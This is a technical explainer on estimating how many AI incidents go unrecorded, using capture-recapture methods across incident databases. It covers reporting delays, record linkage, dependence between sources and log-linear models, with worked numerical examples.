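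Many AI incidents have no clear date. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission distinguishes an incident's start, end and detection dates but does not formally define them. The end could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A biased hiring tool might start rejecting people in 2023, be detected in 2025 and enter a database in 2026.

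*Whose Risks Count?* measured the gap between these dates in AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. Where both dates were known, the record date came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of incidents the gap was more than 485 days. If that pattern held for 2025, a quarter of the harms that began on 1 January would still have been missing from the databases on 1 May 2026. These figures are rough, partly because the records gave a start date for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. The researchers also placed a harm dated only to a year on 1 January, which lengthens some delays, but recent harms that will take years to surface are not in the data yet, which makes delays look shorter.

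Delay causes two problems. The first is that if the analyst sorts incidents by record date, the same incident can fall in 2025 on one list and 2026 on the other. Suppose this hides 12 of the 60 matches in the example, while late records from the previous year keep the lists at their usual lengths. The estimate then rises from 1,885 to 2,356, a 25% error. Sorting by the date the harm began avoids this, but over half of the incidents in *Whose Risks Count?* have no recorded start date.

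The other problem is stopping too early, and how much it matters depends on why reports are late. Suppose the analyst stops when half of each list has arrived, with 195 incidents on A and 145 on B. If delays on the two lists are unrelated, about a quarter of the shared incidents will have reached both, so the overlap is 15. The estimate is 195 × 145 / 15 = 1,885, the same as before, but with about twice the standard error. If the same incidents are slow to reach both lists, perhaps because both depend on a court case, the overlap is 30 and the estimate is about 943, which is an estimate of only the incidents that surface quickly.

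How long to wait depends on the type of harm. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for automated-vehicle incidents in AIID and a median delay of one day for deepfakes after 2021. The two figures are not directly comparable. The curve they fitted to the vehicle delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for much of the gap. They correct for delay by nowcasting, a disease-surveillance technique that scales up recent counts to allow for reports still expected. Their corrections cover the latest six months for vehicles and four for deepfakes. Nowcasting can correct the number of incidents on a list, but it does not identify which late incidents will appear on both lists, so an analyst who needs the overlap is better off waiting.

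### Lists that cover different places or harms

A gap in one list can make the two lists cover different populations, even when both are described as covering the same one. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* compared doctors' notifications with laboratory records for 2003, but one large hospital's laboratory data were unavailable for the first three and a half months. Most patients whom that hospital reported in those months could not be matched to a laboratory record. These unmatched patients make the laboratories appear to miss more cases than they did, which raises the estimated total.

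AI lists differ far more than this. Abraham and colleagues compared automated-vehicle incidents in AIID with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such vehicles on its public roads. AIID had at most 4 incidents in a month, while California had up to 22. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to no more than 0.20, so delay does not explain the difference. The researchers attribute it mainly to journalists covering what is newsworthy while companies report what the law requires. But the lists also differ in scope, since AIID includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas whose drivers were supposed to be supervising. Comparing the raw lists would therefore wrongly count a Tesla crash in Texas as one that California's regulator had missed.

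The remedy is to restrict both lists to the population they share before counting. Suppose list A is worldwide, list B covers only the United States, and 120 of A's 390 incidents happened elsewhere. Of B's 290 incidents, 60 also appear in A, so A covers an estimated 60/290 of American incidents. Dividing A's 270 American entries by that share gives 270 × 290 / 60 = 1,305 incidents in the United States. Using all 390 entries gives 1,885 again, which is a sound worldwide total only if A covers other countries as well as it covers America. That is unlikely if A relies on English-language news.

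The same trimming applies to types and units of harm. If B's threshold is a serious injury, the analyst has to remove minor injuries from A, and the estimate then covers only serious ones. Units are harder to align because, as Mengesha and colleagues observe, some entries in both AIM and AIID combine several events. Such an entry may match several entries on the other list, or no particular one.

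### What the interval leaves out

The 95% interval measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if all five assumptions held. Its formula uses only the two list lengths and the overlap. Lists of 390 and 290 incidents with 60 in common could come from 1,885 incidents and two independent sources. They could also come from 4,000 incidents and two sources that often pick up the same stories, though independent sources would have shared only about 28. The standard interval is 1,485 to 2,243 in both cases, which is far below the true count of 4,000 in the second.

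More data make this worse, because the interval narrows around the same wrong answer. If both lists and their overlap were a hundred times as long, the standard error would shrink from about 10% of the estimate to about 1%. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), two search methods flagged 49 and 56 markets in a sample of 2,000, with 30 in common, and Chapman's formula gave about 91 relevant markets, with an interval of 78 to 104. Because the two methods probably tended to find the same markets, the paper sensibly uses this figure to diagnose how the searches fail and does not present it as a total.

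Using the English cancer registry's nearly 28,000 cases, Seddon and Williams estimated that pathology reports and death certificates together had captured 52.5% of cancers. The large number of cases made the interval very narrow, from 51.4% to 53.5%. The share captured varied by cancer type, from 89% for the oesophagus to 36% for the female breast. They link the low breast figure to survival, because women with breast cancer tend to live longer, so fewer of them appear on death certificates and the two sources overlap less. Those who die soon after diagnosis may also be less likely to have had a biopsy. That would reduce the overlap further and make the estimated total too high, and the interval does not account for this error.

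## Deciding which records describe the same incident

The estimate of 1,885 incidents depends on identifying the 60 that appear on both lists. Some matches are easy to identify, such as when both lists have a robotaxi hitting a cyclist at the same junction on the same afternoon. It is harder to decide when list A has a 2023 news story about an insurer's algorithm cutting short elderly patients' care, and list B has a lawsuit that families filed against the same insurer in 2025. Whether these match depends on details that may be missing from both records, and on whether a lawsuit counts as part of the same incident as the harm it is about.

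*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* links accident records by aircraft registration mark and date, but AI incidents have no comparable identifier. Millions of people use the same chatbot on the same day, so a product name and a date are not enough to identify a single incident.

### One entry, many events

According to Paeth and colleagues, AIID has a single entry for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Suppose list A has an entry like this covering 12 crashes, and list B, a regulator's file, has one entry for each crash. If the analyst links A's entry to only one of B's, the other 11 look like crashes that A missed. With the same evidence, counting A's entry as 12 crashes instead of one increases A from 390 to 401 and the overlap from 60 to 71, which lowers the estimate from 1,885 to 1,638.

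Entries can also overlap within one database. AIID has an entry for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and others for the wider Russian disinformation campaigns. Journalists make overlaps harder to identify when they combine separate events into a larger story and leave out the details that would distinguish them. Some entries contain no countable events. In one, YouTube's algorithm allegedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Any harm would have been to public debate, with no list of victims to count.

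The analyst has to decide what counts as one incident before matching records. In a study of wrongful arrests, one incident is one person's arrest, so an entry that covers several arrests has to be split. If the sources do not give the number of arrests, it is safer to leave the entry out and state that the estimate covers only individually reported cases.

### Record linkage step by step

Statisticians call the matching task *record linkage*. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) reviews its methods, which mostly grew out of work on censuses, medical files and war deaths. The analyst first puts both lists into the same format, with separate columns for details such as company, place and date. The rest of the work has four steps.

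Lists of 390 and 290 entries make 113,100 possible pairs, of which at most 290 can be matches if neither list contains duplicates. Blocking saves work by comparing only pairs that share some feature, such as the company. The software never compares records in different blocks, so a wrong entry in the blocking field permanently loses the match. The month a record was added would be a poor choice of field for AI incidents, because some lists add the same incident months after others.

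For each remaining pair of records, the software checks which fields agree. It can score names by how many letters differ, so that a misspelling does not count as complete disagreement.

**Scoring.** In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter worked out how to combine these comparisons. Each field needs two probabilities: *m*, the chance that it agrees when two records describe the same incident, and *u*, the chance that it agrees when they describe different ones. If γ stands for the pattern of agreement across all the fields, the match score is:

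**W(γ) = log m(γ) − log u(γ)**

This is the logarithm of m/u. If the fields are independent, the analyst can multiply their ratios. The probabilities below are invented.

| Field | *m* (same incident) | *u* (different incidents) | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| City | 80% | 2% | 40 | 0.20 |
| Date within a week | 70% | 1% | 70 | 0.30 |

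When all three fields agree, the combined ratio is 9.5 × 40 × 70 = 26,600. If 90 of the 113,100 pairs are true matches, the odds against a random pair matching are about 1,256 to 1. Multiplying the odds of a match by 26,600 makes them 21 to 1 in favour, or a 95% chance. If the company and city agree but the date doesn't, the ratio is only 115 and the chance of a match is 8%, so the two records probably describe different incidents.

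Agreement on a rare detail is stronger evidence that two records describe the same incident than agreement on a common one. Binette and Steorts give the example of first names, where two records that share "Xander" are more likely to match than two that share "John". Similarly, two incident records that name an obscure start-up are more likely to match than two that name Google.

Multiplying the ratios can overstate the evidence. Robotaxi companies operate in few cities, so two unrelated crashes involving the same company will often be in the same city too, and the ratio of 40 is then much too high. Binette and Steorts describe research in which this problem hardly mattered when the fields made records easy to tell apart. When records were hard to tell apart, a model that allowed for the dependence between fields matched them more accurately. Many AI incident records are probably hard to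 tell apart, since they often lack a victim's name or an exact date.

The analyst sets two thresholds on the match score. Pairs of records above the upper threshold are treated as the same incident, pairs below the lower one are treated as different incidents, and a person examines those in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of false links and missed links, ranking pairs by this score leaves the fewest for people to examine.

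Linkage can be very accurate when the records have good fields. An early computer program linked birth records in British Columbia to the parents' marriage records. It found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong. Errors that small would change the incident estimate by about 1%.

AI incident records may resemble those from El Salvador's civil war. A United Nations commission collected testimony years after the killings and produced 5,395 records, most without a unique identifier. In one example, three records name a José Flores killed in the same municipality in 1981, but each gives a different month for his death (January, February or March). The records could describe the same man or different men, and a human reviewer has no more information than matching software does.

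### What matching errors do to the estimate

In every row of the next table, the analyst sees lists of 390 and 290 entries with 60 in common and estimates a total of 1,885 incidents. Each row shows a different error in those figures.

| Hidden error | Corrected A, B and overlap | Correct estimate | The figure of 1,885 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst missed 30 of 90 true matches | 390, 290, 90 | 1,257 | 50% too high |
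| 20 of the 60 matches are false | 390, 290, 40 | 2,828 | 33% too low |
| 30 entries found only on A are duplicates | 360, 290, 60 | 1,740 | 8% too high |
| 40 entries found only on A are not incidents | 350, 290, 60 | 1,692 | 11% too high |
| 20 entries found on both lists are not incidents | 370, 270, 40 | 2,498 | 25% too low |

The result in the first row holds for lists of any length. Finding only two-thirds of the true matches makes the estimated total 50% too high, because the number of matches is the denominator.

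The last two rows involve what *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) calls phantom records, which seem to represent a real person but don't. False entries on one incident list inflate the estimate, as in the earlier example of 40 such entries. A phantom on both lists lowers it, because the lists then seem to agree more than they do about real incidents. Near misses that make the news could easily reach both lists, so the analyst has to remove them before matching. The analyst also has to remove duplicates, even from a regulator's file, since several SGO reports can describe one crash.

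### Grouping the records of AIID, AIAAIC and AIM

The most detailed published attempt to match the three main trackers is in *Whose Risks Count?*, whose researchers needed a clean set of incidents to compare with companies' disclosures to investors. Their procedure replaces the match score and most of the human review with language models:

1. *Join the obvious matches.* Records that share an AIID number or the web address of an article go together.
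2. *Screen for harm.* A model reads the summary of each AIM event that no AIID or AIAAIC record already covers. It keeps the event only if harm occurred and an AI system contributed. Spyware and ordinary malware do not qualify unless the summary says that AI is part of how they work.
3. *Form clusters.* The software puts records together if their dates are within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries are similar. It measures similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and requires a score of at least 0.2 out of 1. This step combines blocking with comparison.
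4. *Split the clusters.* A model divides each cluster into incidents. It joins records of the same event, of one continuous episode with the same system and company, or of a response such as a lawsuit. It keeps apart separate events of the same kind, articles that round up several events, and the same harm by different companies.
5. *Check the difficult pairs.* The model may not merge two AIID or AIAAIC records in step 4, because human editors have already treated them as separate entries. It judges such pairs one at a time if their similarity is at least 0.3. It does the same for groups that an earlier split may have wrongly separated. Two further runs, which do not see the first answer, check every pair that the model judged to be the same, and the majority decides.

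The result was the 9,001 incidents mentioned earlier, with 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC combined and another 6,129 from AIM.

The model's instructions are to keep records separate when in doubt, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident." This rule is sensible for a catalogue but less suitable for estimating unseen incidents, where the two mistakes shift the estimate by about the same amount. With an overlap of 60, one missed match raises the estimate by 32 and one false match lowers it by 31. Consistently keeping doubtful pairs separate will therefore tend to raise the estimated total.

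The 45-day window probably has the same effect. It would easily cover the two announcements of the Hugging Face breach, which came five days apart. But a family may take a year to sue over a chatbot, and AIM dates its records by the news report. The researchers' definition makes the lawsuit part of the original incident, but step 3 would not put a record of the lawsuit in the same cluster as an earlier record of the incident. A shared article or the later checks may still join some of these pairs.

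Screening only AIM causes a subtler problem. If AIID and AIM both have the same near miss from different newspapers, step 1 does not join the two records, and step 2 discards AIM's because the event harmed nobody. The near miss then looks as if it was never in AIM. This has little effect on a study of company disclosures, but anyone reusing the data to measure overlap would have to screen AIID and AIAAIC as well.

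It is not clear how accurate the grouping is, because the researchers report no agreement figure for whether records belong together. They do report high agreement between their main model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a human coder on the labels given to each incident, such as the type of risk and the company responsible. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.92 on 100 incidents, where 1 is perfect agreement.

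Nor can a reader calculate the overlap from the published totals. An incident that is in both AIM and AIID counts among the 2,872, and the paper does not say how many of those AIM also recorded. The missing number matters a great deal, as these three guesses show:

| Share of the 2,872 that AIM also has | AIM's total | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8,283 | 11,044 |
| 50% | 7,565 | 15,130 |
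| 25% | 6,847 | 27,388 |

Even with the right number, the estimate would assume that AIM is independent of the other two, which it isn't.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew its 1,331 incidents involving children from the same three trackers and gives even less information about their overlap. It attributes 1,143 incidents to AIM, 141 to AIAAIC and 47 to AIID. The researchers removed duplicates but do not explain how they identified them, or which tracker they listed as the source when several had the same incident. The 47 could be all the incidents involving children in AIID, or only those left after the researchers attributed the rest to AIM. AIID's coverage would be very different in the two cases.

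The matching would also be hard to redo from this set, because its AIM incidents have full dates but its AIID and AIAAIC incidents have only a year, so nobody could apply a 45-day window. The set also includes cases with a credible risk of harm, which the OECD would class as hazards. Its authors measured how well two people agreed on the type of harm and the type of failure, but again not on which records matched. They warn that the trackers may record related events separately, and that their counts cover only reported incidents.

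### Correcting the overlap with an audited sample

An analyst can measure the matching errors and correct for them. Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, gives a simple method. Take a random sample of records from list A and have people search list B thoroughly for each one. Count the matches that the original procedure missed, subtract the false ones and scale the difference up to the whole list. With m for the overlap that the procedure found, the corrected estimate is:

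**N ≈ n1 × n2 / (m + missed matches − false matches)**

Suppose reviewers check 100 of list A's 390 records and find 9 missed matches and 1 false match, a net gain of 8. Scaled up to all 390 records, that is about 31 more matches, which raises the overlap from 60 to 91 and lowers the estimated number of incidents from 1,885 to about 1,240.

Basing the correction on a sample of 100 records adds sampling error. Without that error, the standard error of the new estimate would be about 94. Račinskij's formula includes it, which raises the standard error to about 169. In his simulations, the corrected estimate had two to three times the standard error of one with perfect matching, but it was nearly unbiased, including in cases where the uncorrected estimate was 4.5% too high. For a list of 390 records, it would be better to check them all and avoid the sampling error, but that would be much harder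 for AIM's thousands.

Račinskij's simulated lists each covered 70% to 90% of the population. AI incident lists probably cover far less, so false matches matter more. Suppose 90 of A's 390 records have a true match on B and 300 don't. If the procedure misses 5% of the true matches, it loses 4 or 5. If it also gives 5% of the other records a false match, it gains 15. The measured overlap is then about 100 and the estimate is roughly 10% too low, even though both error rates are the same. An audit that looks only for missed matches would lower the estimate further, because it would restore the missed matches and leave the false ones in.

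Other methods try to avoid the manual work. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, estimate the errors from the number of links each record has. If neither list contains duplicates, a record should have at most one link, so records with several are a sign of false matches. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) estimates the total from the linkage model without sorting pairs into links and non-links. Both approaches need a model that describes the records well. For AI incidents, a manual audit seems more trustworthy, because two descriptions of the same event may share little more than a company's name.

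Reviewers can be wrong too, although Račinskij's simulations assume that they find every error. At least two people should check each pair independently and report how often they agree. If they cannot settle some pairs, the analyst can calculate the estimate twice. With 50 certain matches and 30 doubtful pairs, the estimated total is 2,262 if none of those pairs match and 1,414 if all of them do.

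## When one source depends on another

The estimate of 1,885 incidents assumes that A and B separately found the 60 incidents that are on both lists, so that the overlap shows how good each list is at finding incidents. The overlap doesn't show this if B copied the 60 from A, no matter how accurately the analyst matched the records.

### How lists come to depend on each other

The simplest cause of dependence is a shared source, such as the news that feeds AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. It makes the lists overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimated total is too low.

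One list can also import incidents from another. In the extreme case, B imports all 390 of A's incidents and has 620 in total. The formula then gives 390 × 620 / 390 = 620, which is the number of incidents already known, regardless of how many are missing from both lists.

Sometimes a report on one list prompts a report on another. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls such cases "precaptured". This is like setting aside some of the first catch of fish and counting them again in the second. Suppose A's editors alert the regulator to 33 of the 330 incidents that only A had. B grows to 323 incidents and the overlap to 93, so the estimate falls from 1,885 to 1,355. If the regulator records what prompted each report, the analyst can remove those 33 from B.

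Two regulators' files are also dependent if the same companies report to both. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a close parallel, in which the doctors who code diagnoses for France's national hospital database are often also responsible for notifying the disease registers that researchers compare with it. The review reports a strong suspicion of positive dependence and recommends using at least three sources, but only one of the studies it found had done so.

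Dependence can also be negative. Busy editors may skip an incident that another database already covers well. If B's editors skipped half of the 60 shared incidents, B would have 260 incidents and the overlap would be 30. The estimate would rise to 3,380, which is 79% too high.

Two real lists may be connected in several of these ways at once, and the effects may partly cancel out. Lists can also be dependent without any connection, because some incidents are easier to catch than others. Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2019), in *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System*, note that it is usually impossible to separate this cause from the others using the counts.

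### Measuring dependence with an odds ratio

In the two-list example, the odds of being on B are 60 to 330 for incidents on A, and 230 to the unseen number for the rest. Writing θ for the odds ratio between the lists:

**θ = (60 / 330) / (230 / unseen), so unseen = θ × 330 × 230 / 60 = 1,265 × θ**

The usual estimate assumes θ is 1. If the lists tend to include the same incidents, θ is above 1 and the number of unseen incidents is proportionally larger.

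| Odds ratio between A and B | Unseen | Total | Share of incidents on at least one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 633 | 1,253 | 49% |
| 1 | 1,265 | 1,885 | 33% |
| 2 | 2,530 | 3,150 | 20% |
| 4 | 5,060 | 5,680 | 11% |

All four rows are consistent with the same lists and the same overlap. An odds ratio of 2.7 would raise the total to the 4,000 incidents imagined earlier. The analyst has to get θ from outside these two lists, for example by choosing a plausible range or by adding a third list.

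### Adding a third list

Suppose list C, perhaps a catalogue of lawsuits, has 260 incidents. Matching it with the other two gives these invented counts:

| | On C | Not on C |
|---|---|---|
| On both A and B | 20 | 40 |
| On A but not B | 30 | 300 |
| On B but not A | 30 | 200 |
| On neither A nor B | 180 | unseen |

There are now 800 distinct incidents. An analyst can begin by applying the two-list formula to each pair, which gives 1,885 for A and B, 2,028 for A and C, and 1,508 for B and C. *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses*, a study of French children, checked for dependence by comparing such pairwise estimates and odds ratios. The three totals here are fairly similar, but this doesn't rule out dependence. If every pair is positively dependent to about the same degree, all three estimates will be too low.

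The column for C shows that this is a real possibility. The analyst can see how many of C's 260 incidents are on neither A nor B, so none of the four counts is missing. The odds ratio between A and B across all 260 is 20 × 180 / (30 × 30) = 4. A and B therefore strongly tend to include the same incidents, at least among those that reach C.

Outside C, one of the four counts is missing. The natural next step is to assume that the odds ratio there is also 4:

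**40 × unseen / (300 × 200) = 4, so unseen = 4 × 300 × 200 / 40 = 6,000**

That gives a total of 6,800, more than three times any of the pairwise estimates. Zult and colleagues derive the general formula in the same way. If *n* with three digits stands for each count, and the digits show presence (1) or absence (0) on A, B and C, it is:

**n000 = (n111 × n100 × n010 × n001) / (n110 × n101 × n011)**

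With the counts above, this is 20 × 300 × 200 × 180 / (40 × 30 × 30) = 6,000. The formula treats the three lists alike, so it doesn't matter which pair the analyst starts with. The odds ratio between A and C is 3.3 among B's incidents, and the one between B and C is 5 among A's. Assuming that either ratio also holds among the incidents missing from the third list gives 6,000 again.

### The log-linear model

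Statisticians usually write this as a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. Let a, b and c equal 1 for incidents on A, B and C respectively, and 0 otherwise. The full model for three lists is:

**log(expected count) = λ + λA·a + λB·b + λC·c + λAB·ab + λAC·ac + λBC·bc + λABC·abc**

For incidents on no list, a, b and c are all 0, so only λ remains and the expected unseen number is e^λ. The next three terms reflect how many incidents each list catches. The pairwise terms measure dependence between lists. For example, e^λAB is the odds ratio between A and B among incidents not on C. The last term, λABC, measures how that odds ratio changes for incidents on C. The figure of 6,000 assumes that λABC is 0, meaning the odds ratio is the same whether or not incidents are on C.

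The model has eight unknowns but there are only seven counts, so the analyst has to fix one unknown. By convention, the three-way interaction λABC is set to zero. Three lists thus allow any pair to be dependent, which is much more realistic than assuming that two lists are independent. But the estimate now depends on the assumption about λABC, which is harder to think about than dependence between two lists.

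No test on these data can show whether λABC is 0. Let r be the odds ratio between A and B for incidents in C, divided by the same ratio for incidents not in C. The number of unseen incidents is then 6,000 / r, which is 3,000 if r is 2 and 12,000 if r is 0.5. The seven observed counts are the same in each case, so the model fits them perfectly whatever r is. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) treats this as a missing-data problem, which requires an assumption connecting listed incidents to unlisted ones, because models that fit the data identically can give arbitrarily different totals.

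Neither more data nor more lists would help. Four lists give 15 counts for 16 unknowns, and five give 31 for 32, because the number of incidents that appear on no list is always missing. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) adds that the assumption becomes harder to interpret beyond three lists. An expert may have a view on whether two databases overlap more among lawsuits than among other incidents, but hardly anyone could have a view on a four-way term.

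*On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) describes a quantity that is easier to judge, the chance that the last list catches an incident that all the others missed. If there are 6,000 unseen incidents, C caught 180 of the 6,180 that A and B missed (2.9%), but 80 of the 620 that A or B caught (12.9%). So the estimate of 6,800 implies that C is more than four times as likely to catch an incident if another list has it. That is believable if most of the lawsuits follow press coverage, but much less so if C's incidents come from court records that nobody had publicised.

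### Eight models for the same counts

Analysts often try simpler models that leave out some or all of the pairwise terms. With three lists there are eight standard models, and the next table gives their results for the invented counts. G² measures how far a model's fitted counts are from the seven observed ones, with 0 for a perfect fit. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, and lower values are better.

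| Pairs allowed to be dependent | Unseen | Total | G² | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,964 | 21.5 | 29.5 |
| A and B | 1,215 | 2,015 | 21.3 | 31.3 |
| A and C | 1,133 | 1,933 | 21.4 | 31.4 |
| B and C | 1,367 | 2,167 | 15.6 | 25.6 |
| A and B, A and C | 1,200 | 2,000 | 21.3 | 33.3 |
| A and B, B and C | 1,800 | 2,600 | 12.1 | 24.1 |
| A and C, B and C | 1,500 | 2,300 | 15.0 | 27.0 |
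| All three pairs | 6,000 | 6,800 | 0 | 14.0 |

Allowing only A and B to be dependent is the same as merging them into one list of 620 incidents and applying the two-list formula with C, which gives 620 × 260 / 80 = 2,015. This could suit AI trackers that draw on the same news. An analyst could combine AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into one list and compare it with a regulator's file, though the combined list would still have to be independent of that file.

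If two pairs of lists are dependent, the remaining pair has to be independent, both among incidents on the third list and among those not on it. For example, the model that leaves out the term for A and B uses the incidents not on C to estimate the number of unseen incidents as 300 × 200 / 40 = 1,500.

### Why the best-fitting model can be wrong

Analysts usually choose the model with the lowest AIC. Here the choice looks easy, because the model with all three pairs has an AIC of 14.0 and the next best has 24.1. Every simpler model also fails a standard test of fit at the 5% level. An analyst following this procedure would report 6,800 incidents, with a 95% interval of about 3,600 to 13,800.

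But three other models also fit the counts perfectly. Each keeps the three-way term and drops one pairwise term instead, so it also has seven parameters. Their totals are 2,000, 2,300 and 2,600, the same as for the models with two dependent pairs. For example, the simpler model that gives 2,300 fits badly because it assumes that A and B are independent among C's incidents, where the odds ratio is 4. Adding the three-way term removes that assumption and leaves only the assumption that A and B are independent outside C. The estimate of 1,500 unseen incidents relies only on this second assumption, so both models give the same total, and the data cannot contradict the assumption.

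Analysts normally exclude these three models by requiring any model with a three-way term to include all the pairwise terms too. This rule reflects a belief that complicated dependencies are unlikely where simpler ones are absent. Jones and colleagues quote the statistician Cormack, who called the assumption of no highest-order term an "act of faith", and they show how ordinary referrals violate this assumption.

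In one of their simulations, two otherwise independent lists pass 20% and 30% of their cases to a third. The referrals make the first two lists dependent among cases on the third list, but not among cases outside it, so the three-way term is not 0. The true population was 200,000, but the all-pairs formula gives about 174,000 when applied to their simulated counts. The model with the right structure, which the rule excludes, gives about 199,000. When one list refers cases to only one other and the lists are otherwise independent, a pairwise term is enough.

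They also had real data on people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10. Records of drug treatment, arrests and probation contained 192,551 people. Courts and police refer people to treatment, and people arrested for possession may end up on probation, so dependence was certain. These are the results of the four models that fitted perfectly:

| Terms in the model, besides one for each list | Estimated users |
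|---|---|
| All three pairs | 927,000 |
| Treatment–arrest, treatment–probation and three-way | 373,200 |
| Treatment–arrest, arrest–probation and three-way | 288,000 |
| Treatment–probation, arrest–probation and three-way | 404,000 |

The usual procedure gives an estimate of 927,000, with an interval of 840,700 to 1,024,800. That is over three times the previously published figure and would mean that 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used these drugs, which experts considered infeasible. Adding prison records as a fourth list raises the estimate further, to 1,614,000 under the best-fitting of the 113 standard models.

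Zhang and colleagues explain that AIC can compare how well models describe the observed counts, but it can't check what each model implies about the missing count. They reanalysed another of Jones and colleagues' simulated populations of 200,000, in which one list passes a fifth of its cases to another and two pairs of lists are dependent for other reasons. No log-linear model that can be fitted to three lists has the right structure for this population. Of the eight standard models, the one with the lowest AIC estimated a total of 306,540. The independence model had the worst AIC, but its estimate of 199,910 was almost exactly right because its errors happened to cancel.

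Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of lists from a population of 5,000. The standard rules selected the all-pairs model in 996 of them, and its estimates averaged 8,053. When they allowed all 127 possible models for three lists, the model selected most often gave an average estimate of 3,040.

They also point out that the standard models leave out many totals that fit the data equally well. In the invented example, none of the eight models gives a total between 2,600 and 6,800, yet 4,000 fits the counts just as well. It would mean that the odds ratio between A and B is 4 among incidents on C and about 2.1 among the rest, which is plausible. A reader who saw only the table of models might mistakenly think the evidence ruled out 4,000, because the form of the models excludes it.

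Estimates from simpler models vary less by chance, but for AI incidents this is a poor reason to choose one, because a narrow interval around the wrong number is worse than a wide one. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise choosing the assumption about the missing count openly, based on how the lists work, and testing how the total changes under other assumptions. They say nobody should publish an estimate from the data if no assumption can be justified.

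### When the lists barely overlap

Even if the three-way term were 0, the all-pairs estimate would rest on a few small counts. Each of the 20 incidents on all three lists accounts for 300 of the estimated 6,000 unseen incidents. If the analyst fails to match C's record of one of these 20, it looks like two incidents, one on A and B and another on C alone, and the estimated total falls by about 400. A missed match always raises the estimate with two lists, but can lower it with three.

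Small counts also tend to make the estimate too high. Zult and colleagues extend Chapman's correction by adding 1 to each count in the denominator of the three-list formula. In the example, this lowers the estimated number of unseen incidents from 6,000 to about 5,480. In their simulations of three independent lists and a population of 100, the uncorrected all-pairs estimates averaged 112.7 and the corrected ones 100.1. The correction removes only the bias from small samples, not the bias from a wrong assumption.

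The formula can fail if one of the counts is 0. If no incidents are on A and B alone, it divides by zero. If none are on all three lists, it estimates that there are no unseen incidents. In *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data*, Chan, Silverman and Vincent (2019) describe this problem with lists of human-trafficking victims, where it is normal for some pairs of lists to share nobody. An empty overlap can mean that the lists cover different people, that they are negatively dependent, or that they are short.

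When two lists have no overlap, the best-fitting value for their pairwise term is minus infinity, but ordinary software stops at some large negative number and reports a meaningless standard error. For one pair of Dutch lists it gave −20.8 with a standard error of 5,778, which makes the term look useless. But Chan and colleagues calculated that, without the term, the chance of seeing no overlap was below one in a thousand.

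Some models have no single best estimate. Chan and colleagues give a small example in which A alone has 40 cases, B alone has 30, C alone has 20, and A and B share 6. Of the eight standard models, three have no best-fitting estimate and a fourth has many equally good ones. Their method checks for both problems. It starts by assuming the lists are independent, then adds pairwise terms one at a time, but only if the observed overlap would have a probability of 2% or less without the term. To calculate an interval, it repeats the whole selection on resampled data, so that the interval allows for the chance of picking a different model.

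This method clearly improves on standard software. In simulations based on British trafficking data, its 95% intervals contained the true total 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the usual method. In New Orleans, eight lists together contained 185 victims, and 18 of the 28 pairs of lists had no victims in common. The method estimated 1,184 victims, with an interval of 717 to 1,657, or 997 victims without pairwise terms. These results look stable, but the method considers only pairwise terms, so it relies on the same untestable assumption about higher-order terms. AI incident lists may be even sparser, and no model could produce a useful estimate from the handful of wrongful arrests recorded for 2024.

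### The aviation corpus that contained its own comparison lists

Denys Kolomiiets planned a three-list estimate for *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, which combines aviation records from 128 sources. Kolomiiets would have compared the corpus with two worldwide compilations, the Aviation Safety Network (ASN) and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives (B3A), to estimate how many accidents were missing from all three.

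By the time Kolomiiets finished the corpus, it contained both compilations. Every ASN record in it is therefore also a corpus record, so the two-list formula gives 279,485 × 24,797 / 24,797 = 279,485, which is just the size of the corpus, with no unseen accidents. Kolomiiets dropped the estimate for this reason. He argues that a model with interaction terms would not have fixed the problem, because such terms describe dependence between separate lists, and here the corpus contains the ASN list.

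He is right if the corpus is treated as a single list. Log-linear models require every combination of lists to be possible, but here an accident cannot be on ASN or B3A without also being in the corpus. Three of the seven counts must therefore be 0, which turns the all-pairs formula into 0 divided by 0.

But the corpus records which sources contributed to each entry, so an analyst can separate the sources again. An entry is one aircraft's involvement in an accident or incident. The published totals are enough to divide the entries among ASN, B3A and all the other sources, nearly all of which are official.

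| Sources that recorded it | Entries |
|---|---|
| Other sources only | 216,725 |
| ASN only | 21,217 |
| B3A only | 31,558 |
| Other sources and ASN | 226 |
| Other sources and B3A | 6,405 |
| ASN and B3A | 2,995 |
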